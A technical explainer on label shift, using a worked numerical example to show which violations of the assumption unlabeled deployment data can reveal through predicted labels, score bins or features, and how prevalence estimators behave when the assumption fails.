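# What Unlabeled Deployment Data Can and Cannot Reveal About Violations of Label Shift

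## Label shift and what it implies for unlabeled inputs

Label shift is the assumption that the proportions of the classes may have changed between the data used to build a classifier and the cases it is used on, but that the cases within each class look as they did before. For example, a disease may have become more common or a kind of fraud rarer. The assumption is attractive because it lets people who run classifiers work out the new proportions, and correct the classifier for them, without labeling new cases. However, the lack of labels also makes it hard to check whether the assumption is true.

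The *source data* are the labeled cases on which developers built or validated the classifier, and P denotes their distribution. The *deployment data* are the unlabeled cases the classifier meets in use, with distribution Q; much of the literature calls them target data. Each case has an input x (an X-ray, say, or a list of symptoms) and a class y, which in deployment nobody has recorded. The *class proportions*, p(y) in the source and q(y) in deployment, are the shares of each class in the population. They also go by the name of class priors or, for a single class, prevalence. The *class-conditional distribution*, p(x | y) or q(x | y), is the distribution of inputs among the cases of one class. Label shift then means

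q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every class y,

with q(y) free to differ from p(y). Statisticians often call the same assumption prior probability shift.

The usual reason for assuming label shift is causal. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the observation that diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak of pneumonia brings in more pneumonia patients, but it need not change how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, likewise recommends the assumption when class membership causes the features. The main alternative is covariate shift, under which the frequency of the inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. That would be a poor assumption in the outbreak. If cough were the only recorded symptom, the probability of pneumonia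 given a cough would rise, which is consistent with label shift but not with covariate shift. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, without any link between P and Q, the unlabeled cases carry no information about their classes.

Label shift failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because the distribution of symptoms among infected people changed between the delta and omicron variants. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, used a British symptom-tracking app to compare 4,990 people who tested positive when delta was dominant with 4,990 who tested positive when omicron was, matched on age, sex and number of vaccine doses. Loss of smell fell from 52.7 to 16.7 percent of cases, while sore throat rose from 60.8 to 70.5 percent. The participants were vaccinated and symptomatic, and they reported their own symptoms, so these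 percentages do not carry over to all infections. But the matching makes it unlikely that age or vaccination explains such a large drop in loss of smell.

In *RLSbench*, a benchmark for classifiers under imperfect label shift, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) regard such violations as normal. They point out that during the same pandemic, the rate of positive cases changed together with treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the genetic makeup of the virus. In medical imaging, the equipment may cause the violation. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of tumours that look different on different scanners.

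### The mixture condition

Although label shift is a statement about classes that nobody observes in deployment, it has a consequence for the inputs alone. The derivation takes two lines:

q(x) = Σ q(y) q(x | y)

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x | y)

where the sum runs over the classes. The first line is the law of total probability and holds in any population. The second replaces each deployment class-conditional distribution with its source counterpart, which is exactly what label shift permits. The result is the *mixture condition*: the deployment input distribution equals some weighted average of the source class-conditional distributions, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. An analyst can estimate q(x) from the unlabeled cases and p(x | y) from the labeled source cases, so the weights are the only unknowns.

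The same argument works for a *summary* g(x) of the input, such as a predicted label, a score or a vector of features. If the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed, neither has the distribution of anything computed from them. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) note in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* that it is enough for the class-conditional distributions of the summary to be the same in both populations. This assumption is weaker than label shift, and they call it weak prior shift.

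Label shift implies the mixture condition, so if no weighted average of the source classes reproduces the deployment distribution, label shift is false. The condition can also hold when label shift is false, because classes that have changed can still add up to a mixture of the old ones. Vaz and colleagues give the example of a deployment population in which everyone, positive or negative, looks like a source positive.

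### A running example

In a small example, a classifier gives each case a low, middle or high score and flags the cases that score high. Half the source cases are positive.

| Population | Low | Middle | High (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source negatives | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Source positives | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Source overall | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Deployment A | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Deployment B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

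Deployment A satisfies the mixture condition with a prevalence of 0.20. Taking 80 percent of the negative row and 20 percent of the positive row gives 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58 in the low bin, 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18 in the middle bin and 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 in the high bin.

Deployment B has the same flag rate, 0.24, but no prevalence fits it. The middle bin holds 20 percent of source negatives and 10 percent of source positives, so any mixture of the two puts between 10 and 20 percent of cases there, while Deployment B has 30 percent. If these figures are exact population values, label shift cannot hold for B.

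### Estimating the class proportions

Analysts who accept label shift want the proportions q(y), or equivalently the *class weights*

w(y) = q(y) / p(y),

the deployment proportion of each class divided by its source proportion. In deployment A the weight is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4 for positives and 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6 for negatives. Developers can retrain the classifier with each source case counted w(y) times, or leave the classifier alone and rescale its output probabilities. The correction matters. In the source data a flagged case is positive with probability 0.40 / 0.45, about 89 percent. In deployment A, if label shift holds, the figure is 0.16 / 0.24, about 67 percent, though the classifier and the score are the same.

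According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), there are two dominant approaches to estimating these quantities from a trained classifier.

One inverts the *confusion matrix*, the table of how often the classifier gives each predicted label to cases of each true class. Lipton and colleagues call their version black box shift estimation, because it uses nothing from the classifier except its outputs. The analyst first fills in the matrix from held-out source data, then counts how often each label comes up in deployment, and finally solves the linear equations that connect the counts to the class weights. In the example, positive flagged cases make up 0.40 of the source and negative flagged cases 0.05; the unflagged shares are 0.10 and 0.45. Writing w₁ for the weight of the positives and w₀ for that of the negatives, the equations for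 deployment A are

0.40 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.24

0.10 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.76

and their solution is w₁ = 0.4, w₀ = 1.6, as it should be.

With two classes the calculation collapses into a formula that epidemiologists have used for decades. The sensitivity of a test is the share of positives it flags, here 0.80, and its specificity is the share of negatives it leaves unflagged, here 0.90. Then

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

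which gives 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, who showed that the raw frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. (Here it would be 0.24.) Machine-learning researchers know the formula as adjusted count. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the law of total probability and stress that sensitivity and specificity must be transportable to the new population. That requirement is label shift again, applied to the predicted label.

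Inverting the matrix works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, provided that the matrix is invertible and every class present in deployment also occurs in the source data. The matrix is not invertible for a test that flags positives and negatives equally often. The denominator in the formula above is then zero, and the flag rate carries no information about prevalence. A better classifier still helps, because the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows as the matrix gets closer to being singular.

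The other approach, maximum likelihood, finds the mixture of source classes under which the observed deployment cases are most probable. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker introduced the standard procedure in 2002. It applies expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the class proportions, starting from the source proportions. In the expectation step, the analyst multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the current estimate of that class's weight, then rescales the results to sum to one for each case. In the maximization step, the analyst averages these revised probabilities over all deployment cases to get the new class proportions. The analyst repeats the two steps until the proportions settle.

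In the running example, the source probabilities of being positive are 0.125, 0.333 and 0.889 for the three bins. On deployment A, the prevalence estimate starts at 0.50, falls to 0.346 after the first round, 0.272 after the second and 0.238 after the third, and continues to fall toward 0.20.

EM uses the classifier's probabilities directly, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that among source cases given a 70 percent chance of being positive, about 70 percent are positive. Neural networks often aren't calibrated until someone adjusts their outputs on held-out data. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues prove that calibration and an invertible confusion matrix are together enough for the maximum-likelihood estimate to converge to the true weights. They also show that the maximum-likelihood and confusion-matrix estimators both choose a summary of the input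 and look for the weights whose mixture matches the deployment distribution of that summary. In their experiments on synthetic data and two standard image collections, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than the confusion-matrix estimator. The two performed about equally when maximum likelihood was given only the coarse information in a confusion matrix, so its advantage came from the detail that is lost when probabilities are reduced to a predicted label. Zhang and colleagues have since proposed a method that updates the proportions one case at a time, and it beat EM on the same two image collections. All these comparisons assume label shift, so a better score doesn't mean an estimator is safer when that assumption fails.

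For deployment B, the Rogan-Gladen formula again returns a prevalence of 0.20, because it uses only the flag rate, which is again 0.24. The calculation gives no sign that the middle bin's frequency is impossible under label shift. EM on the three bins would also return some prevalence, because a best-fitting mixture exists even if it fits poorly.

### Changed proportions or a broken assumption

Two questions about deployment data are easy to confuse: whether the class proportions have changed, assuming label shift holds, and whether label shift holds at all. Much of the software and literature on "label shift detection" addresses the first question and assumes that label shift holds.

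Lipton and colleagues propose a typical test. They prove that, under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, the class proportions are unchanged exactly when the distribution of predicted labels is unchanged. An analyst can therefore compare predicted labels in the two populations with any standard two-sample test and interpret a difference as a change in class proportions. They tried this on images of handwritten digits, removing a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets but not from the test set. When half the fives were removed, their test detected the change more often than a leading test on the raw images did. But removing fives at random does not change the distribution of images within that class, so label shift held by construction. The experiment therefore measures only how well the test detects changes in class proportions when label shift holds.

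Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define their label-shift test for clinical systems in the same way. Their null hypothesis is that the class proportions are equal before and after deployment, and they note beside it that they assume the class-conditional distributions are stable. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that if the class-conditional distributions are fixed, any change in the inputs must come from the class proportions. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on that assumption.

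In the running example, the flag rate drops from 0.45 in the source to 0.24 in both deployments. With equal sample sizes, a test on the flags gives the same p-value for both, and a monitoring team that assumes label shift will report the same fall in prevalence, from 0.50 to 0.20. That report is at least consistent with all three bins for deployment A, but it is unfounded for deployment B.

The COVID figures illustrate how far off such a report can be. Suppose a crude screening rule flags everyone who has lost their sense of smell, no uninfected person has lost theirs, and 10 percent of the people screened are infected in both periods. With the sensitivities from Menni and colleagues, the flag rate falls from 5.3 percent under delta to 1.7 percent under omicron. With enough data, a statistical test for changed proportions will wrongly indicate that prevalence changed. The Rogan-Gladen formula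 with the old sensitivity will give a new prevalence of 3.2 percent, less than a third of the true 10 percent.

Lipton and colleagues are aware that their test can react to other kinds of change. A difference in predicted labels shows that P and Q differ, but attributing it to class proportions depends on the label shift assumption. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that detecting a shift is not enough in the clinic, and that one has to identify whether the prevalence, the images, or both have changed.

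Vaz and colleagues write that earlier tests assume prior shift and evaluate whether the prevalence is the same in both samples, whereas theirs evaluates whether the assumption is reasonable for the data. Their null hypothesis is the mixture condition, which holds if some prevalence between 0 and 1 reproduces the deployment distribution of the chosen summary. The violations such a test can detect depend on that summary. Deployment B passes when the summary is flags alone, because its flag rate of 0.24 is a valid mixture of 0.10 and 0.80. The violation is detectable only when the analyst keeps the low and middle bins separate.

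## Choosing whether to compare predicted labels, scores or features

A count of equations gives a first idea of which violations each summary makes testable.

### Counting surplus equations

Suppose there are K classes and the summary takes m values, which may be predicted labels, score bins or cells of a table. The mixture condition supplies one equation for each value j:

q(g = j) = Σ q(y) p(g = j | y).

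The m frequencies on the left sum to one, so only m − 1 of them are free. The K class proportions also sum to one, so there are K − 1 unknowns. That leaves (m − 1) − (K − 1) = m − K surplus equations once the analyst has solved for the proportions. (The count assumes that the source classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class has a distribution that the analyst could build by adding and subtracting multiples of the others.)

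With predicted labels, m equals K and the surplus is zero. If the confusion matrix is invertible, the equations have an exact solution for any frequencies whatever, including frequencies from a population that violates label shift. Only a negative proportion in the solution can betray the violation. In the running example the single equation is

0.10 + 0.70 q = flag rate,

where q is the prevalence. Every flag rate from 0.10 to 0.80 gives a possible prevalence, so both deployments pass.

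With three score bins there is one surplus equation. The flag rate still gives q = 0.20, but the middle bin must now hold 0.20 − 0.10 q = 0.18 of the cases. It does in deployment A, while in deployment B it holds 0.30. Eliminating q gives the same constraint in a form that needs no estimate of prevalence:

3 × low + high = 11 × middle.

Both source classes satisfy this equation, so every mixture of them does too. Both sides equal 1.98 for deployment A, but for deployment B the left side is 1.62 and the right side is 3.30.

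When the summary has fewer values than there are classes, even the class proportions cannot be determined. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives an extreme example with a numerical label and a feature that takes only two values. The first value made up about 0.16 of the source data and 0.40 of the deployment data. Tasche ran EM from three different starting guesses for the label distribution. Each run matched the 0.40 almost perfectly but ended at a different label distribution. Such a close fit is weak evidence for label shift, because the summary is too coarse to produce a bad fit.

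Tasche (2024) notes in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* that a system with more equations than classes may have no exact solution, so analysts look for the proportions that bring the two sides as close as possible. In real samples, some distance always remains. It can be used to test for label shift, but an estimator that reports only the proportions discards it.

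Analysts can also add equations by using several histograms at once. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) describes two such methods: HDx makes a histogram of each feature, and HDy makes a histogram of the classifier's score for each class. With d histograms of b bins each, there are at most d(b − 1) − (K − 1) surplus equations. However, separate histograms do not show changes in how features occur together. If two symptoms used to be independent and now always appear in the same patients, the frequency of each may be unchanged. A joint table would show the change, but three features with ten bins each make 1,000 cells, most of them nearly empty in a sample of ordinary size.

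### When a violation in the inputs is harmless

A finer summary gives more equations but isn't always better, because it can also reveal violations that don't bias the prevalence estimate. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter images, the label shift assumption fails for the pixels. But if the classifier still flags 80 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the right prevalence.

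Vaz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their ratio estimator replaces the flag rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula with averages of any numerical summary g(x):

prevalence = (deployment mean − negative mean) / (positive mean − negative mean).

The estimate converges to the true prevalence under weak prior shift, where the distribution of g(x) within each class stays the same, as long as the mean of g(x) differs between the two classes. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about features that a neural network learns. Under their *generalized label shift*, some representation of the input has the same distribution within each class in both populations, even if the input itself does not. According to Tasche's 2026 paper, if the representation keeps all the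 information in the input about the class, in both populations, the whole change between them is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

The difficulty is that unlabeled data do not show whether a given violation is harmless. Two different populations could have produced deployment B:

| Possible origin of B | Prevalence | Negatives (low, middle, high) | Positives (low, middle, high) |
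|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives changed | 0.20 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Positives changed | 0.40 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |

Both explanations reproduce B's frequencies of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24 exactly. If the negatives changed, some moved from the low bin to the middle one without crossing the threshold for a flag, so sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and the estimate of 0.20 is right. If the positives changed, sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.45, and the estimate is half the true prevalence.

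Even when the change does not harm the prevalence estimate, it can matter for other uses of the classifier. Suppose the negatives changed and the analyst rescales the classifier's probabilities with the correct class weights. A case in the middle bin then gets a probability of 0.02 / 0.18, or 11 percent, when the true figure is 0.02 / 0.30, or about 7 percent. Weak prior shift on flags justifies conclusions about flags, but correcting individual scores requires the scores to be stable within each class.

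### What the posterior keeps and what it hides

Among all summaries, the source posterior p(y | x), the probability of each class given the input in the source population, has a special status. By Bayes' rule p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y), so the mixture condition becomes

q(x) = p(x) Σ w(y) p(y | x),

where w(y) is the class weight. The factor p(x) does not depend on the weights. As Garg and colleagues use in their analysis of maximum likelihood, the deployment cases therefore bear on the weights only through their posteriors. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*: once the analyst knows the posterior of every deployment case, the rest of the input adds nothing to the estimate of the class proportions. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a matching definition for classification, under which a summary is sufficient if the probability of the class given the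 summary equals its probability given the full input.

This holds only if the mixture condition is true. With two classes, and with s(x) for the source probability of being positive, the equation above reads

q(x) / p(x) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) s(x).

Under label shift, the ratio of deployment frequency to source frequency must be the same for all inputs with the same score and must change linearly with the score. In the running example, the three bins have scores of 0.125, 0.333 and 0.889. The ratios for deployment A are 1.45, 1.20 and 0.53, which lie on the line 1.6 − 1.2s, where s is the score. The ratios for deployment B are 1.15, 2.00 and 0.53, which do not lie on any line.

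A histogram of scores can test whether the ratio follows a line, but not whether it is constant among inputs that share a score, because the histogram adds those inputs together. Suppose the middle bin of the source consists half of images from an old scanner and half of images from a new one, all with a posterior of one third. Under the mixture condition, the images from each scanner in that bin should make up 9 percent of all cases in deployment A. If all 18 percent come from the new scanner, the condition fails for the images but still holds exactly for the scores.

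The estimate of 0.20 is still right if one in nine of those middle cases is positive, as label shift on the scores would imply. But the new scanner may also have changed which patients fall in the middle bin. If the other two bins are unchanged, prevalence could be anywhere from 0.18 (if none of the middle cases is positive) to 0.36 (if all are). Comparing features would at least alert the analyst to the scanner. A later section covers changes that do not show up even in the full inputs.

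*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a parallel case for a monitor that does receive labels. The monitor scores how typical each pair (x, y) is, ranks the score among those of earlier cases, and turns the rank into a p-value. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are uniform. A *conformal test martingale* is a running bet against uniformity, and a large gain is evidence that the data have changed.

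Hallberg Szabadváry scores each case by the true density of y given x before the change, which is the ideal score for prediction. In the example, x and y are normal variables with variance one and correlation one half, so the score depends only on the difference y − x/2. The monitor therefore misses every shift of the mean along the line y = x/2, however large. When the mean moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the old and new clouds of points do not overlap, but the p-values stay uniform over 10,000 new cases and the bet gains nothing. A much smaller move to (2, 2) changes the distribution of y − x/2 and drives the bet above 10²⁵⁵.

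These missed shifts do not harm the predictions in Hallberg Szabadváry's example, where the relation of y to x is stable by construction, so the prediction intervals remain valid and no wider than before. An analyst with unlabeled deployment data cannot assume such stability, because a stable histogram of scores does not show whether the scores still relate to the labels in the same way. How often exact blindness occurs in practice is also an open question, though Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that it may be rare or impossible for scores from flexible models such as neural networks.

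The note's remedy is a second score that measures distance from the old mean. Combining the two scores reveals the shift to (20, 10). Running two separate monitors is another option, but each then needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate down, which makes small changes harder to detect.

### What each summary costs

A summary that is good for estimating prevalence separates the classes. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows that with n deployment cases and perfectly known source classes, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a large-sample variance of

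q² (1 − q)² / (n × variance of the deployment posterior).

A classifier that separates the classes well gives posteriors near 0 and 1, so their variance is large and the estimate is precise. With 100 cases and a prevalence of 0.20, Tasche calculates a standard deviation of 0.102 for a classifier with an AUC of 0.76 and 0.057 for one with an AUC of 0.92. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative.)

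A more detailed summary can make label shift testable while barely improving the precision of the estimate. For 100 cases from deployment A, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0610 with flags alone and 0.0607 with three bins. Keeping the low and middle bins separate reduces the standard deviation by less than one percent, but it provides the only surplus equation, which reveals the violation in deployment B. An analyst who chose the summary for its precision would see little reason to keep those bins separate.

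A check needs more deployment cases when the violation is smaller. Deployment B has 12 percentage points too many cases in the middle bin, at the expense of the low bin. If the source frequencies are known exactly, about 90 cases are enough to put B three standard errors away from the equation 3 × low + high = 11 × middle. If the excess were 2 points, reaching three standard errors would take about 3,100 cases.

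The source frequencies have to be estimated from labeled source data, which are often scarcer than unlabeled deployment data. Vaz and colleagues prove that the number of labeled cases limits how small the error of the prevalence estimate can get, however many unlabeled cases there are. By their formula, with 1,000 held-out source cases, half of them positive, the flag-based estimate has a standard error of 0.016 at a prevalence of 0.20, even with unlimited deployment data. Finer bins leave fewer labeled cases in each. Among 100 held-out positives, only about ten fall into the middle bin, so the share of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.03. The held-out cases have to be separate from the training data because a classifier tends to look better on its training data than it is.

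Researchers have changed their advice on the number of bins. According to *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024), the inventors of HDy tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 110 bins and took the median of the eleven estimates, while later critics argued that the best number is usually below 20. In a simulation with the true posteriors, Garg and colleagues found that error fell steadily as they added bins, but they warn that with a fixed amount of source data, more bins could lead to overfitting. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimator on binned scores that accounts for uncertainty from both the labeled validation set and the unlabeled test set, so its reported uncertainty reflects how few examples some bins contain.

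Running EM directly on the classifier's probabilities requires them to be calibrated, but a histogram works with any fixed score if the analyst uses held-out data to measure the frequency of each bin within each class. The share of positives among the source cases in a bin is a calibrated probability for that bin. The values 0.125, 0.333 and 0.889 in the running example are such shares.

The evidence on features is mixed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting changes in data and found that tests on a pretrained classifier's outputs did best overall. On medical images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on outputs were better than tests on features at detecting changes in prevalence. But tests on outputs detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, no better than the false alarm rate. With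 250 mammography examinations in the test set, they detected 25 percent of scanner changes, while tests on features detected at least 80 percent with every trained network.

The results also depended on which network supplied the features. Features from the diagnostic classifier did poorly at detecting changes in the sex ratio. This fits the argument about posteriors, since training a network to diagnose does little to preserve information that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected 85 percent of these changes with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. A network trained only on everyday photographs worked well, so a hospital does not need to train its own.

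Both studies tested whether two samples differ at all, so detecting a change in prevalence counts as a success, even though such a change doesn't violate label shift. The results for scanners and sex ratios are more relevant here because those changes alter the images within each class. To use features to check for label shift, the analyst first has to account for changed class proportions, which requires labels for the source features.

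Running a second classifier is an easier way to add information. With two classes, the two classifiers' separate flag rates give one surplus equation. The four-cell cross-table of their flags gives two surplus equations, because it also shows how often the classifiers agree. If the second classifier nearly always repeats the first, two of the four cells are almost empty and the extra equations have little power.

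| Summary | Surplus equations | Held-out labeled data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | None | Enough for the confusion matrix | Nearly every violation fits |
| Scores in m bins | m − K | Enough for each bin within each class | Misses changes among inputs with the same score |
| Two classifiers, cross-tabulated | K² − K | Enough for each cell within each class | Adds little if the classifiers are alike |
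| Features from a neural network | Many | Labeled features from every class | May reject over harmless changes |

### A rule for choosing

The analyst should check the summary of the data that the correction will use, along with a finer one. If the correction estimates prevalence from flags, the finer summary is a histogram of scores with the flag threshold as a bin edge. The histogram needs more bins than there are classes, but few enough that the held-out data can estimate each bin with an error smaller than the smallest violation worth finding. If the correction rescales the probabilities of individual cases, the scores themselves must be stable, and the finer check should use a second classifier or features from a network that was not trained on the task. Retraining on reweighted source cases relies on the full input, so the analyst should check features from the start.

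The analyst should fix the summary and the bins before looking at the deployment data, because anyone who tries enough summaries will find one that fails by chance and another that passes. If a classifier's vendor supplies only predicted labels, the surplus of equations over unknown class proportions is zero. The analyst should then ask for the scores or run a second classifier on the same cases before relying on a good fit.

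## Checking for impossible class proportions and disagreeing estimators

Predicted labels leave no surplus equations, but the one solution they give may still be impossible. Suppose the classifier in the running example flags only 6 percent of deployment cases. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives

(0.06 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −0.057,

a negative prevalence, since no mixture of the source classes has a flag rate below 0.10. Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the observed flag rate could not have arisen from the assumed sensitivity and specificity at any prevalence. One possible reason is that the validation data do not carry over to the new population.

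Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, point out that impossible proportions can come from either a failure of the label shift assumption or noise in small samples. They study networks, where they think the assumption often fails. For example, if the labeled users of a social network all come from one part of it, users elsewhere who hold the same opinion may look different.

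### Why software hides the raw value

Most software never displays an impossible estimate such as −0.057, which is reasonable for estimation. Lipton and colleagues set negative class weights to zero before retraining, because a negative weight would make training favor errors on that class. Vaz and colleagues note that the true proportions are always valid, so moving an impossible estimate to the nearest valid one reduces its squared error. This trimming also keeps the variance finite when the estimated denominator of the ratio falls near zero.

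With two classes, the nearest valid value to an impossible estimate is 0 or 1. With more classes, the result depends on the method. If the raw solution is (−0.10, 0.30, 0.80), clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1 and rescaling gives (0, 0.27, 0.73). Projection, which finds the closest valid set of proportions, gives (0, 0.25, 0.75). *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) uses projection in its implementation of the estimator by Vaz and colleagues. QuaPy, a Python package for estimating class proportions, clips by default but can project instead. For solutions outside the valid range, it also offers a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive proportions. With two classes, a softmax turns a raw estimate of −0.057 into an ordinary-looking prevalence of 0.25.

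Bunse's *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count* describes clipping and rescaling as an ad hoc correction that can add error. The alternative searches only among valid proportions for those that best reproduce the frequencies of the predicted labels. On a text benchmark with 28 classes, this search had an absolute error of 0.0158, compared with 0.0222 for inverting the matrix. Building the softmax into the search, instead of applying it afterward, reduced the error to 0.0130.

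The raw value is still worth keeping, because after clipping, −0.057 looks the same as a true zero. The constrained search also returns a prevalence of 0, which predicts a flag rate of 0.10 when the observed rate is 0.06. If the program reports this gap of 4 percentage points, it warns the analyst just as the negative estimate does. The analyst should log the raw solution before clipping it. In QuaPy, this requires the exact solver with normalization turned off.

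Applied researchers often build the truncation into the formula. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* sets negative estimates of the share of people with antibodies to zero. Its formula also uses the target specificity, because measuring the actual specificity would have required splitting a small dataset. If the cutoff missed its target, a negative estimate could have revealed this, but the truncation removes it.

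*From Alarms to Probabilities*, a 2026 study of human review of industrial vibration alarms, also truncates estimates at zero, but it varies the reviewer's false-positive rate over a range. That rate was 0.579 in a blind test on hard cases, while the study assumes 0.05 to 0.10 for groups of easier cases. When the rate depends heavily on which negatives are in the group, an estimate of zero may only mean that the analyst used the wrong rate.

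### Chance or violation

Negative estimates are common under perfect label shift when a class is rare. If the true prevalence is 0.02, the expected flag rate is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.114, only 1.4 percentage points above the rate expected with no positives. In a sample of 500 cases, the standard error of the flag rate is also 1.4 points, so about one sample in six gives a negative prevalence estimate. If there are no positives, about half of samples do. An alarm that went off at every negative estimate would therefore be useless for rare diseases or rare kinds of fraud.

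The analyst has to look at how far the flag rate is below the limit. At the limit of 0.10, the standard error for 500 cases is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134. A flag rate of 0.06 is about three standard errors below the lowest rate that label shift allows, and chance would produce a rate that low in fewer than one sample in 500. The standard error should be calculated at the limit because the test assumes that the true rate is 0.10. The usual variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the observed rate of 0.06 instead, which gives 3.8 standard errors and overstates the evidence.

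Both calculations treat the source rates as known. But the analyst estimates specificity from held-out negatives, and an error in that estimate shifts the limit. An error in sensitivity matters much less when prevalence is near zero, because its contribution to the variance is multiplied by the square of the prevalence.

| Held-out negatives | Share of samples with a negative estimate, true prevalence 0.02 | Distance of a 0.06 flag rate below the limit |
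|---|---|---|
| Source rates known exactly | 16% | 3.0 standard errors |
| 500 | 24% | 2.1 standard errors |
| 100 | 34% | 1.2 standard errors |

Collecting more unlabeled cases barely helps in the last row. The limit is estimated from 100 held-out negatives and has a standard error of 0.03, so a flag rate of 0.06 would be only 1.3 standard errors below it even with unlimited deployment data.

A corrected prevalence estimate can depend heavily on a few labeled cases. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The validation data for the test covered 221 infected people but only 32 uninfected ones, of whom one tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four fifths of the variance came from the 32 uninfected people.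 If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the estimate would have been −1 percent.

### Wild weights from a weak classifier

Impossible proportions can also mean that the classifier barely separates the classes. Suppose it flagged 50 percent of positives and 45 percent of negatives. The denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula would be 0.05 instead of 0.70, which would multiply any error in the flag rate by 20. At a true prevalence of 0.20, the estimate from 500 cases would have a standard error of 0.45, even with exact source rates. More than a third of samples would give an estimate below 0 or above 1, even if label shift held perfectly.

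With several classes, the usual symptom is a pair of extreme weights. If a classifier can hardly tell two classes apart, the data determine their combined share fairly well but not how it splits between them, so one class may get a large positive weight and the other a negative one. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. If merging them removes the negative weight, confusion between the two classes probably caused it.

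The analyst can check for this problem before deployment by computing the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. When the entries are shares of all source cases, this value is 0.35 for the classifier in the running example and 0.025 for the weak one. A perfect classifier would reach 0.5 with two equally common classes. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the weights that is proportional to one over the square of this value, so the bound is nearly 200 times larger for the weak classifier.

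Their algorithm sets all weights to 1, meaning no correction, when the smallest singular value falls below a threshold. Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, instead shrink the estimated weights toward 1, and more strongly when data are scarce. Either precaution can protect the corrected classifier, but it also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a weight near 1 may mean either that nothing changed or that the data were insufficient to estimate the change. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that a departure from label shift adds a term to their bound on the classifier's error, proportional to the size of the departure. Moderate weights do not reveal that size.

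Software can hide a weak classifier more completely. According to Bunse, an early release of QuaPy returned the unadjusted frequencies of the predicted labels whenever the matrix was not invertible. Those frequencies are always valid proportions, so a range check cannot reveal the problem. In Bunse's experiments, two of the five classifier settings produced matrices that were not invertible.

To tell whether extreme weights come from a weak classifier or a violation of label shift, the analyst can draw artificial deployment samples from the held-out source data. Each sample has as many cases as the real one, and its class proportions are the valid ones closest to the raw estimate. Label shift holds in these samples by construction, so if they often produce weights as extreme as the real ones, the real weights are not evidence against label shift.

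### Estimators that should agree

Deployment B passes the range check when the analyst uses only flags, because a prevalence of 0.20 is possible. Comparing estimates that use different parts of the data can reveal the violation.

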